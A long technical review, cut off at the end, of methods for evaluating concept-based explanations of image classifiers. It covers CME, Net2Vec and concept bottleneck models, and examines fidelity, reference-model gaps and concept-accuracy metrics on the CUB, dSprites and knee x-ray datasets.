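# Evaluating Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Stage by Stage

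## Concept-based explanations and their two stages

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties that a person can name and check, such as the colour of a bird's head. An image classifier computes a label from pixel values, and the numbers it computes in between mean little to a human reader. Many other explanation methods mark the pixels that mattered most for the label. Such a map shows where the evidence lies, but if it highlights a bird's head, it doesn't show whether the head's colour, its shape or the beak mattered.

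Suppose a photograph shows a red-headed woodpecker. Someone with a field guide would first note that the bird has a red head and a long beak, then look up which species has both. A concept-based explanation likewise turns the pixels into values for "red head" and "long beak", then turns those values into a species.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) use this same species as an example in *Now You See Me (CME)*. In their notation, the original model f maps an input x directly to a label. The input-to-concept function p maps x to a list of k concept values, and the concept-to-label function q maps that list to a label. If p outputs 1 for "red head", 1 for "long beak" and 0 for "yellow belly", then q receives (1, 1, 0) and no other information about the photograph. Kazhdan and colleagues call f concept-decomposable if some p and q approximate it well, so that f(x) ≈ q(p(x)). A network may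 lack this property. For example, one that recognises woodpeckers partly by the tree trunks behind them will be hard to approximate using only bird attributes, however carefully someone fits p and q.

"Concept" is also used more loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists four kinds of concept: attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar inputs that an algorithm finds, prototypes (training images or pieces of them), and short text descriptions of a class. We can check p against true values most directly when the concepts are attributes that people have defined and annotated. These attributes can have more than two values. "Shape", for example, can be square, ellipse or heart. Many methods first split such an attribute into separate yes-or-no questions, and p can then output yes for two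 of them at once.

### Explaining a network that already exists

Post-hoc methods leave f as it is and look for concepts inside it. A well-known one is T-CAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The analyst collects images that show a concept, say striped wings, and others that do not, runs both sets through f, and records each image's activations, the numbers that a chosen layer outputs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the activations of birds with striped wings. For every image of a class, the analyst then computes whether moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the class score. The T-CAV score is the fraction of images for which it does.

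The linear classifier in this procedure is a probe, a simple model that tests what information the activations contain. Some methods stop at this step. Net2Vec fits weights over all the filters of a convolutional layer to predict one concept. Network Dissection looks for single units whose activation overlaps the image region that annotators marked for the concept. Other methods start without a list of concepts. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments and clusters the segments by their activations, while CRAFT takes random crops and factorises the matrix of their activations. A person can then look at each group and try to name it.

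Unlike a T-CAV score or a single probe, CME, the method of Kazhdan and colleagues, produces a full pipeline. For each concept, it trains a predictor on every layer under study, keeps the one with the lowest error, and combines the chosen predictors into p. It then fits q, a decision tree or a logistic regression, to the labels that f outputs rather than the true labels, so q learns to imitate f, including its mistakes. Poeta and colleagues classify CME as explainable by design, since the extracted model can also work as a classifier on its own. Kazhdan and colleagues present it as a way to analyse f, and that reading matters more for testing because it means the extracted model has to match f.

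Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, is an open question for all of these methods because nobody trained f on the concepts. A successful probe shows that beak length can be recovered from the activations, but not that the later layers use it. The network might encode beak length as a by-product of tracing the head's outline and identify the species by plumage. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) treat high probe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. They point out that even when a direction predicts the concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes.

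T-CAV measures an effect on the class score, but a direction that separates striped wings from plain ones may also reflect other differences between the two sets of images. Discovered concepts have a similar weakness. *FaCT* (2025), which proposes a rival design, objects that the concepts CRAFT extracts play no direct part in the prediction, so their importance has to be approximated in ways that may be unfaithful.

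### Building the concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) replaces f. Koh and colleagues build one by taking an ordinary network, resizing one layer to k units, one for each concept, and adding a training loss that pulls each unit towards the annotated value of its concept. The layers up to that point are p and the rest are q. The label depends on the image only through the k concept values. A user can read these values, and can also overwrite one, for example by changing "red head" from 1 to 0, and recompute the label. This is called an intervention.

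Since the pipeline is the model, there is no separate f for the explanation to misdescribe, so the explanation can seem guaranteed to be faithful. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on bottlenecks, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) give the usual claim that the concept activations themselves serve as the explanation. They note that this assumes the label is independent of the image once the concepts are known (y ⊥ x | c), which means the concepts must capture everything in the image that bears on the label.

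Users can inspect how the concept values lead to a label, at least when q is simple. But the architecture cannot guarantee that the unit named "red head" measures red heads, because training rewards that unit for producing the right value on the training images, whichever image features it uses. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, give the example of a "curved beak" score that follows cues to the species as a whole. They distinguish this from a failure after the bottleneck, where the label predictor relies on information that the concepts do not express. One form of that failure is leakage, in which the scores carry label information beyond what the concepts mean.

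Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bottleneck has to detect its concepts properly and that each concept's representation has to encode only the intended meaning. They note that most bottleneck designs do not ensure this. The case for testing bottlenecks is therefore as strong as it is for post-hoc methods, but the test is whether the values the model uses represent the concepts they are named after, rather than whether the model uses the concepts.

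Post-hoc concept bottleneck models sit between the two families. They keep the feature-extracting layers of an existing network frozen, learn a small projection from its activations to concept scores, and train a new classifier on those scores. The concept labels often come from a different dataset, or from a vision-language model that judges which concepts an image shows. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) defines faithfulness differently for these models: the projection is faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concept values over the images of the task at hand. Because this definition does not involve the original network's predictions, a projection could satisfy it perfectly even if that network labelled images on some other basis. Accurate classification does not establish faithfulness in this sense either,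 because a classifier that receives enough scores may be able to reconstruct the original activations from them without relying on the scores' intended meanings.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues describe three training schemes, which differ mainly in the inputs used to train q. Each training example consists of an image x, its annotated concept values c and its true label y. Let L be the error in the label and M the total error in the k concept values. The sums run over the training examples.

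| Scheme | Loss for p | Loss for q | What q receives in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ M(p(x), c) | Σ L(q(c), y) | The annotated concept values |
| Sequential | Σ M(p(x), c), after which p stays fixed | Σ L(q(p(x)), y) | The predictions of the finished p |
| Joint | Σ [L(q(p(x)), y) + λ M(p(x), c)] | The same sum, minimised together with p | The predictions of a p that is still changing |

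Under independent training, q learns from clean concept labels, but at test time it receives p's predictions, which contain errors that were absent from its training data. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training q on p's predictions, so q can learn to give little weight to a concept that p predicts badly. The label loss does not influence p in either scheme.

In joint training, the label error flows back through q into p, so training can move the concept scores in whatever direction helps predict the label. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the concept annotations. As λ falls towards zero, the model becomes a standard network trained only to predict the label, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential scheme. For bird classification, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 after searching for the model with the highest task accuracy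 that still kept concept accuracy high.

When the concepts are yes-or-no properties, the training methods also differ in what q is trained on. For each concept, p computes a real-valued score, which a squashing function converts into a probability. An independently trained q learns from zeros and ones. In the sequential and joint versions of Koh and colleagues, q takes the raw scores, so it might receive 4.1 for "red head" in one photograph and 0.3 in another. These differences in score can reflect uncertainty about the head's color, but they also allow leakage.

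### Two recurring datasets and three scores

The standard test bed is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a single annotator judged each image and added a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts and marks whether each is visible. The annotators were crowdworkers without birding expertise, and some attributes are hard to tell apart. For example, one worker may label a belly red where another would label it rufous.

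To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If annotators marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that were present, after the vote, in at least 10 species, which left 112. Most later work uses this processed version. Its labels are class-level, so all images of a species share one list of concept values. The original annotations are instance-level and record what a worker reported for each photograph. Class-level labels mark a tail pattern as present even in images where the tail is out of view, and they give males and females of a species the same plumage. Both problems affect nearly every score computed from these labels.

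CUB is also limited for testing explanations of an existing network, because it doesn't specify which attributes a classifier must use to name the species and so provides no ground truth for what f has learned. dSprites provides one. It consists of computer-generated black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one shape. Six factors completely determine each image: colour (always white), shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). The dataset contains each combination once, for a total of 737,280 images.

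Kazhdan and colleagues reduced dSprites to a more manageable 36,864 images by keeping fewer rotations and positions, and defined two tasks on them. In one, the label is the shape. In the other, each of the 18 combinations of shape and scale is a separate class. A network that always gets the label right must have learned exactly the factors that define it, so an analyst knows in advance what a good explanation should find. The dataset is less realistic, however, because every combination of factors occurs equally often and no factor predicts another, whereas the attributes of real birds tend to occur together.

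The evaluations on both datasets use three scores. Concept accuracy is how often the predicted concept values match the annotated ones. Task accuracy is how often the predicted label matches the true label. Fidelity is how often the full pipeline's label matches the label from f, whether or not f is correct. If f mistakes the woodpecker for a sapsucker and the pipeline outputs "woodpecker", the pipeline's task accuracy rises but its fidelity falls.

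## Benchmark submodels and what each comparison isolates

Benchmark submodels help to identify why a full pipeline loses accuracy, which the pipeline's score alone does not show. If q(p(x)) predicts the right species for 71% of photographs, p may have predicted the attributes wrongly, q may have combined them badly, or the attributes may not suffice to tell 200 species apart. Each benchmark submodel is trained separately for one stage or for the whole pipeline, and its score is a reference for what that stage or pipeline can achieve.

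For bird classification, Kazhdan and colleagues took all their reference models from one trained bottleneck model. They compared CME's p with the part that predicts concepts, CME's q with the part that predicts the species from those concepts, and the extracted pipeline with the whole bottleneck model. Their numbers don't fully support some of their conclusions. But because they compared every stage on the same photographs, the study is a good case for working out what such comparisons can and cannot isolate.

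### How CME extracts p and q

CME builds p from the best predictor of each concept in any layer of f, and it needs concept labels for only a small share of the training images. With 10 layers and 112 concepts, the analyst trains 1,120 predictors and keeps 112 of them:

p(x) = (g₁(h₁(x)), …, gₖ(hₖ(x)))

hᵢ(x) stands for the activations of the best layer for concept i, and gᵢ for the predictor that takes them as input. Different concepts can use different layers, which matters because layers near the input tend to represent simpler properties than those near the output.

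On dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues used concept labels for only 100 images. They predicted concepts with label spreading, which passes known labels on to unlabelled images with similar activations. On CUB, they used 15 labelled images per species (3,000 in all) and switched to logistic regression, which worked better there than label spreading.

The analyst can fit q to f's labels on all the training images, because p supplies concept values for the unannotated ones. A person can read the resulting tree or regression directly. The tree for the dSprites shape task, for example, branches on the value of "shape".

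### The Net2Vec baseline and the bottleneck reference

The study's rival method for extracting p comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, who asked whether single filters of a convolutional network encode concepts or whether it takes combinations of filters. To predict whether a concept appears in an image, they average each filter's activation over all positions in the image and fit a logistic regression to the averages:

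P(concept present) = σ(b + Σ wⱼaⱼ)

In this formula, aⱼ is the average activation of filter j, wⱼ is its learned weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Kazhdan and colleagues used such regressions as an alternative p and, as with CME, fitted a q to the predictions of p.

The Net2Vec version of p uses a single convolutional layer for all concepts, and averaging discards information about where in the image a filter responded. It also handles only yes-or-no concepts, so it splits "shape" into three separate questions and picks the answer with the highest probability. Net2Vec has no rule for choosing the layer, so Kazhdan and colleagues gave it the one that worked best, which in every task was the convolutional layer closest to the output.

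Kazhdan and colleagues use a bottleneck reference model that Koh and colleagues trained with the sequential scheme and released. It solves the same classification task as f using only concept scores, and it is not trained to imitate f. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore describe it as an "upper bound" on the concept information that a model can learn from the data and on the task accuracy that this information allows.

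### dSprites: one network, two very different extractions

The dSprites tasks needed no bottleneck reference because the label definitions already determine what f must have learned. Kazhdan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each task, and both networks classified every test image correctly. Fidelity and task accuracy are therefore equal for any pipeline extracted from these networks.

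| Task | CME fidelity | Net2Vec fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (3 classes) | 100.0% | 24.5 ± 3.6% |
| Shape and scale (18 classes) | 99.3 ± 0.5% | 38.3 ± 4.0% |

The first network classifies the shape correctly every time, but the pipeline extracted with Net2Vec scores 24.5%, below the 33% or so it would get by always answering "square". An analyst who had only Net2Vec might wrongly conclude that the network had never learned shape. CME found the relevant concepts in the dense layers, which Net2Vec does not use because they come after the last convolutional layer. A low score for an extracted pipeline is therefore weak evidence about f until someone has tried a better extractor.

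CME's success is also easier to achieve than it looks. In the shape task, the concept and the label are the same, so a predictor that reads a late layer can recover the network's answer. In the other task, each class has one shape and one scale, so a predictor could infer both values from the class. The scores show that the correct concept values can be recovered from f, but not that f computes shape and scale first and then combines them.

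Kazhdan and colleagues also count it as a success that CME predicted the irrelevant concepts, such as position, poorly. This is consistent with f having discarded them. But with 100 labelled images and 16 horizontal positions, CME had only about six examples per position, so a shortage of labels could have lowered those scores too.

### CUB: three gaps

For CUB, f is Inception-v3, a standard image classifier that Kazhdan and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the species. The concept scores below are F1 scores, which are high when a predictor finds most of the concepts that are present and adds few false ones.

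| Model | Concept F1 | Task accuracy | Fidelity to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model f | – | 82.7 ± 0.4% | – |
| Sequential bottleneck | 92 ± 0.5% | 75.7 ± 0.6% | 77.5 ± 0.2% |
| CME | 86.3 ± 2.0% | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 74.4 ± 3.1% |
| Net2Vec | 85.9 ± 2.3% | 69.8 ± 1.5% | 73.8 ± 2.8% |
| q on annotated concepts | – | 96.4 ± 0.5% | – |

Errors cluster in ways the averages don't show. By the study's misprediction-overlap measure, CME got at least four concepts wrong on a quarter of the test images.

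The original model, f, scores 82.7 and the bottleneck scores 75.7, a gap of 7.0 points. Both are Inception-v3 networks for the same photographs and species, but the bottleneck has to name the species from 112 concept scores, while f can use anything in the image. The gap suggests that the concepts leave out something that helps f.

**The bottleneck scores 4.9 points higher than the extracted pipeline, CME (75.7 vs. 70.8).** Both use the same 112 concepts, but the bottleneck's p is a whole network trained to predict them, whereas CME extracts them from f, a network trained only on species. The gap might mean that f represents the concepts less well than a network can.

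That reading is not safe, because too much else differs between the two models. The CUB training set has 5,994 images, so the bottleneck learned from about twice as many concept labels as CME. The bottleneck's training also adjusted the image-processing layers, which CME leaves frozen. Its q receives raw scores, as the sequential scheme prescribes, while CME's q receives predicted concept values. Finally, CME's q is trained to copy f, while the bottleneck's q is trained to predict the true species, and this difference alone may account for some of the 4.9 points.

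The submodel given annotated concepts scores 96.4 and the bottleneck scores 75.7, a gap of 20.7 points. Both use a logistic regression, q, to map concepts to species, but the first uses the annotated values and the second uses p's predictions. The gap overstates how much p's errors lower the score, because all photographs of a species share one annotated list, so with annotated values q only has to recognise 200 fixed lists.

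The 7.0 and 4.9 points add up to 11.9, the full gap between f and the extracted pipeline. The 20.7 points aren't part of that sum because they are measured from a model that is never given a photograph. The 1.0-point difference between CME and Net2Vec is smaller than the variation between runs. With yes-or-no concepts and a deep network whose last convolutional layer already represents complex features, CME loses most of the advantage it had on dSprites.

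### Controls that change one thing at a time

Koh and colleagues had already trained several models that help to explain the 7.0 points. They used CUB and 36,369 knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of patients with or at risk of arthritis. Each x-ray's label is a severity grade from 0 to 3, and radiologists also graded each x-ray on ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing.

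The benchmark includes three controls besides the independent, sequential and joint bottlenecks. The standard model has the same layers as a bottleneck model, including the narrow one with k units, but is trained without concept labels. The "no bottleneck" model is also trained without concept labels and lacks the narrow layer. The multitask model predicts the concepts as a side task, but its label predictor can use any information in the network.

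| Model | OAI error (root mean square) | CUB error (share of wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 |
| Standard | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 |
| No bottleneck | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 0.173 ± 0.003 |
| Multitask | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 0.162 ± 0.002 |

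On CUB, the error rates of the standard model and the one without a narrow layer differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Passing the image through a layer of 112 numbers therefore has almost no effect on accuracy. The sequential bottleneck has a layer of the same size, but its error rate is 6.8 points higher than the standard model's, so the extra errors come from requiring those numbers to match the concept labels.

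The multitask model also learned from the concept labels, and it had the lowest CUB error of any model, 1.3 points below the standard model. Concept labels evidently help a network learn about birds as long as it does not have to compute the species from the concepts alone. This result considerably narrows the possible causes of the 7.0-point difference, and the CME study could not have narrowed them this way with only f and a single bottleneck.

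On the x-rays, the order reverses, and the sequential and joint bottlenecks beat the standard model. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential bottleneck performed about as well as the standard model did with all of it. Radiologists use the ten findings to assign the grade, so a model that learns them has learned most of what it needs to predict the grade.

Neither study includes a model that imitates f without using concepts. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) includes one for a fraud-detection task on transaction records. Its explainer predicts concepts and uses them to reproduce an existing classifier's score. The paper measures fidelity as one minus the mean absolute difference between the two scores, rather than as agreement on labels. For a classifier made of decision trees, the explainer reached 91.4% and the imitator without concepts reached 93.3%. For a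 neural classifier, the figures were 97.1% and 98.4%.

Of the 8.6-point shortfall from 100% on the tree-based classifier, 6.7 points remained when concepts played no part. Bento and colleagues suspect that a neural imitator copies another neural network more easily than trees. A similar control for CUB would show how much of CME's 25.6-point shortfall in fidelity comes from the concepts and how much from the difficulty of copying f.

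### What a gap can mean

The table gathers these comparisons. Each gap has a tempting explanation, but in every row something else could also produce it.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What varies | What a gap suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and bottleneck | Photographs, species labels, type of network | Whether the label must pass through the concepts | The original model uses information that the concepts lack | A poorly trained p or q in the bottleneck |
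| Bottleneck and extracted pipeline | The list of concepts | Whether p is a network trained on concepts or a reading of f's activations | f represents the concepts imperfectly | Fewer concept labels, simpler predictors, a q that copies f's mistakes |
| q on annotated concepts and full bottleneck | The list of concepts, the linear form of q | Annotated or predicted concept values | Errors in p reduce task accuracy | Annotations that give away the species |
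| CME and Net2Vec | f, the way of fitting q | How the analyst reads concepts from f | One extractor misses concepts that f represents | Variation between runs |
| Standard and no bottleneck | Training images and labels | Presence of a layer with k units | A narrow layer loses information | Variation between runs |
| Multitask and standard | Freedom to use any information for the label | Concept labels in training | Concept labels help the network to learn | Extra tuning of the weight on the concept loss |
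| Joint and sequential bottleneck | Type of network, concepts | Whether the label error can adjust p | Training on the task improves the concept scores | Leakage |
| Concept-free and concept-based imitator | The classifier to imitate | Whether the imitator must use concepts | The concepts cannot account for some outputs | Competition between the two training goals |

### Why the reference is not an upper bound

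Suppose A(p, q) is the task accuracy of a pipeline, and A* is the highest accuracy that any choice of p and q could reach. A trained bottleneck is one such choice, so its accuracy is at most A*. Its 75.7% is therefore a lower bound on A*, apart from sampling error in the test set, and other choices of p and q might do better.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, build this distinction into a definition. They measure how well a set of concepts can reproduce the outputs of f by the smallest error over all eligible functions q:

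completeness error = inf_q RMSE(f, q∘p)

RMSE is the root mean square difference between outputs, and "inf" denotes the greatest lower bound over all those functions. Any particular q gives an error at least this large. A good fit can therefore show that the concepts suffice, but a bad fit may be due to either the concepts or the chosen q. This definition fixes p. A bottleneck reference is further from a true limit because its p could also be improved.

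Koh and colleagues' own results exceed the supposed bound. Their joint bottleneck uses the same type of network and the same 112 concepts as the sequential one, but it classifies 80.1% of the birds correctly instead of 75.7%, and its average concept error is 0.031 instead of 0.034. With the joint model as the reference, the gap to f shrinks from 7.0 points to 2.6. The joint model is an imperfect reference, though, because label information may leak into its concept scores. When Koh and colleagues fed q probabilities instead of raw scores, the joint model's accuracy fell to 77.6%. They suspect that this change makes training harder, so the drop doesn't measure leakage.

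Other designs give lower reference figures. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck on ResNet18, a smaller network, and reached 72.6%. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which fits label predictors to nested sets of concepts, reports 73.75% for a strictly sequential version with all 112 concepts. Subtracting these figures from the same 82.7% gives gaps of 10.1 and 9.0 points. Since the gap ranges from 2.6 to 10.1 points with the same concepts, it can hardly depend on the concepts alone.

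A black-box network, which uses no concepts, is no more reliable as an upper bound on accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls its black-box model the gold standard for class accuracy and reports 91.9% for it on CUB. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), the black box reaches only 81.7%, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, matches it at 81.8%. On the knee x-rays, bottlenecks are more accurate than the black box.

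Image resolution alone can change the accuracy of such a reference model. In *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?*, Kriuk and Sobhy (2026) trained the same small vision transformer on CUB at several resolutions. Its accuracy rose from 88.5% with images 224 pixels wide to 90.2% with images 448 pixels wide. Comparing the 75.7% bottleneck with the 448-pixel network would give a gap of 14.5 points, twice the one in the CME study, even though nothing about the concepts had changed.

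These references are all better described as estimates than as bounds. Saralajew and colleagues similarly measure the accuracy of classifiers that see only annotated concepts, and call it a reference band rather than a strict upper bound.

### Does the original model use non-concept information?

Kazhdan and colleagues conclude from the CUB results that f must use information outside the concepts, since a model restricted to concepts cannot match its accuracy. They also conclude that f is not concept-decomposable, meaning that no p and q approximate it well.

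The gap does not establish that f uses information outside the concepts, because it compares f with only one bottleneck, and a better-trained bottleneck closes most of it. The x-ray results show the opposite problem. The bottlenecks beat the standard model there, so the same reasoning would give no sign that the standard model uses non-concept information. Yet when Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on that model, the probes recovered the concepts with an error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the sequential bottleneck. A network can rely on evidence outside the concepts and still be less accurate than a bottleneck, in which case the difference in accuracy would not reveal that reliance.

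The claim about decomposability fails for a simpler reason. Let p run f on the photograph x and return the annotated concept list of the species f predicts, and let q return the species with that list. Saralajew and colleagues note that the class-level labels give each species a unique list, so q(p(x)) equals f(x) for every image, including the images that f gets wrong. Under the definition, f is therefore perfectly concept-decomposable, regardless of how it recognises birds. The definition becomes informative only if p is restricted, for example to the part of the image that a concept describes. The CME study found only that two particular ways of building p and q did not approximate f closely.

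The conclusion may well still be true, and a more direct experiment by Koh and colleagues supports it. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training each species had its own category of background, and at test time the pairings were different. The standard model's error was 62.7%, while the three bottlenecks had errors between 48.2% and 49.6%. A network trained only on species evidently uses the background to predict species. The bottlenecks evidently use it less, but their concept errors were still about 0.07, roughly double those on ordinary photographs. Because the experiment made the link between species and background unusually reliable, it doesn't show how much f in the CME study depended on backgrounds.

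### Is the missing concept information impossible to learn?

Kazhdan and colleagues also drew a conclusion about the cause of the gap. They trained a logistic regression on the annotated concepts and ranked the concepts by the size of their coefficients. The top 32 of the 112 were enough for a task accuracy above 96%. They then replaced the values that CME and the bottleneck had predicted for the most important concepts with the annotated values, increasing the number of replaced concepts from 0 to 32.

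Kazhdan and colleagues made these replacements in both the training and test data, and trained a new q at each step. By contrast, an intervention on an already trained bottleneck leaves q unchanged and gives it corrected values it did not see in training. With all 32 concepts corrected, task accuracy exceeded 96%, about 14 points above f. The correction improved both the bottleneck and CME. Since the bottleneck was trained directly on the concept labels and still lacked this information, they inferred that models cannot learn it from the data, and attributed this to properties of the dataset, such as unrepresentative images, rather than to the architecture or training.

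The experiment shows that p's errors on these 32 concepts matter. But it holds the network type and training scheme fixed, so it can't rule out either as the cause. Besides correcting mistakes, replacing predictions with annotations gives q some information about the correct species, because the annotated values come from a vote within that species.

The lookup construction gives a direct counterexample. Applied to f, it gets all 112 concepts right on at least the 82.7% of test images for which f names the right species. A q that reads the species off the list would also be right on 82.7% of them, which is 7.0 points above the supposed upper bound and requires no model from outside the study. If the best of Kriuk and Sobhy's plain single-resolution classifiers replaces f, both figures rise to about 90%. That classifier learned from the same 5,994 training images, although it started from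 a network pretrained on a much larger collection. The concept information is therefore learnable, as measured by class-level labels.

Such a p would be useless as an explanation, because it identifies the species first and then outputs that species' attributes. Kazhdan and colleagues could still be right about the narrower claim that a model can't read all 112 values from what a single photograph shows of each body part. If the tail is hidden, for example, more training won't let the model read the tail's attributes from the image. Testing that claim requires labels that record what each image shows.

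## Measuring how well concepts are predicted

The direct way to test p is to compare its outputs with annotated concept values. Most papers report a single average over all concepts and images, usually accuracy. When concepts are rare, this average can be high even if p has learned nothing.

### Accuracy, F1 and area under the curve

Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a bird with a red head. A predictor p that always answers "absent" is right on 950 of the photographs, an accuracy of 95%. Any real predictor has to beat this majority-value baseline, which rises as the concept gets rarer.

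The F1 score ignores correct "absent" answers, which are the only ones the constant predictor gets right:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of red heads that p detects, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of red heads it misses. Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that p gives a higher score to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table compares three predictors that output only yes or no.

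| Predictor | Red heads found (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 30 | 10 | 97.0% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 93.0% | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Predictor B finds four-fifths of the red heads but still has a lower accuracy than the constant predictor. A has the higher F1 and B has the higher AUC, because B's 60 false alarms lower F1 heavily but are only a small share of the 950 images without a red head, which is what matters for AUC. Each measure can be misleading on its own. If a concept is present in 90% of images, always answering "present" gives an F1 of 0.95. When p outputs graded scores, AUC depends only on their order, so a p with a high AUC can still have a badly placed cutoff and pass wrong yes-or-no values to q.

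Always predicting "absent" on CUB gives a baseline accuracy close to 80%, if Koh and colleagues computed F1 over all concept values together. Their bottleneck has an error rate e of 0.034 and an F1 of 0.92, so true positives make up F1 × e / (2(1 − F1)), or about 0.20, of all values, and roughly a fifth of the values are "present". The average imbalance they report, about 1 to 9, suggests a baseline of 90%, but an average of ratios gives extra weight to the rarest attributes. Against the 80% baseline, the bottleneck's 96.6% accuracy removes about five-sixths of the errors, which is a good result, though less striking than 96.6% looks on its own.

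Koh and colleagues also weighted the training loss to keep the model from mostly predicting "absent". For the knee x-rays, they dropped 8 of the 18 clinical findings because each had the same value in at least 95% of the training data, which left too few positive examples to learn from. The published average for x-rays therefore covers only the findings that were common enough to predict.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Saralajew and colleagues compared a joint bottleneck with a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. On CUB's original per-image labels, the bottleneck had higher accuracy (80.2% against 74.8%) but lower AUC (0.640 against 0.702). This would be expected if much of the bottleneck's accuracy came from predicting "absent". On class-level labels, the bottleneck scored higher on both measures.

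The choice of labels matters even more. Saralajew and colleagues found that class-level labels agree with the per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, or about 84% when they kept only annotations marked as definite. A p that reproduced every annotator's judgement would therefore score about 82% on the labels that most papers use, while ordinary bottlenecks score about 95%. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, so a p that described each photograph correctly might score somewhat higher than 82%. But to reach the mid-90s, a model has to use cues to the species to fill in values that the photograph doesn't show.

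### How errors spread over images

An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors fall on a few images or on many. Kazhdan and colleagues give the example of a p that predicts shape correctly on 90% of dSprites images and scale correctly on 90%. If both predictions fail on the same images, 10% of images contain an error, compared with 20% if they fail on different images. In the second case, a q that depends on both values can be right on only about 80% of images.

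Their misprediction-overlap measure (MPO) keeps this information. Let eᵢ be the number of wrong concepts on image i, out of n test images:

MPO(m) = (1/n) Σ 1[eᵢ ≥ m]

The bracket is 1 when image i has at least m wrong concepts and 0 otherwise. Adding up MPO(1), MPO(2) and so on to MPO(k) gives the average number of errors per image, so an analyst can calculate the usual error rate from this curve, but not the other way round. An analyst can also restrict eᵢ to the concepts that matter for the task. On CUB, where nobody knows which these are, Kazhdan and colleagues counted all 112.

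On CUB, CME's MPO(4) was 0.25, meaning that it mispredicted at least four concepts on a quarter of the test images. Net2Vec's values were within one percentage point of CME's at every m. The bottleneck did better but still made errors on a substantial share of images.

These figures can be compared with what we would expect if errors were independent. At the 3.4% error rate of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck, an image has 112 × 0.034 ≈ 3.8 errors on average. If those errors were independent, about 2% of images would have none (0.966¹¹² ≈ 0.02) and about 53% would have four or more. CME has a lower F1 than the bottleneck and presumably makes more errors overall, but only 25% of its images have four or more, so its errors must be concentrated in a minority of images.

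*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports the share of CUB images for which every concept is predicted correctly, which allows a direct check. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Concept accuracy | All 112 right | All 112 right if errors were independent | Errors per image that has any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 96.4% | 36.4% | 1.6% | 6.3 |
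| Concept embedding model | 96.5% | 39.6% | 1.8% | 6.5 |
| Energy-based model | 97.3% | 71.3% | 4.7% | 10.5 |

The standard bottleneck gets every concept in a list right more than twenty times as often as it would if its errors on different concepts were independent. Differences in difficulty between concepts can't explain this, because if errors were independent, unequal error rates would make a fully correct list less likely for the same average accuracy.

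Class-level labels offer a simple explanation. As in the lookup construction, recognising the species is enough to get all 112 values right, while mistaking it for another species gives the wrong value wherever their lists differ. The energy-based model strengthens this pattern by choosing concepts and species jointly so that they fit each other. The paper attributes the gain to the model's use of correlations among concepts. With class-level labels, using those correlations is hard to distinguish from recognising the species and filling in its list.

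The same paper's results on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labeled with attributes, fit this explanation. The standard bottleneck predicts 83.7% of the attribute values correctly and gets all eight attributes right on 38.1% of images. If its errors were independent across attributes, it would get all eight right on only 24% of images. With only eight attributes there is less room for a large gap, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

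The change in how errors are spread matters more to someone reading an explanation than the energy-based model's extra 0.9 points of concept accuracy. Most of the model's lists are perfect, but a faulty one contains ten or eleven errors on average, and the accuracy figure doesn't help the reader tell whether a given list is faulty.

### Learnable from the data, or encoded in the network

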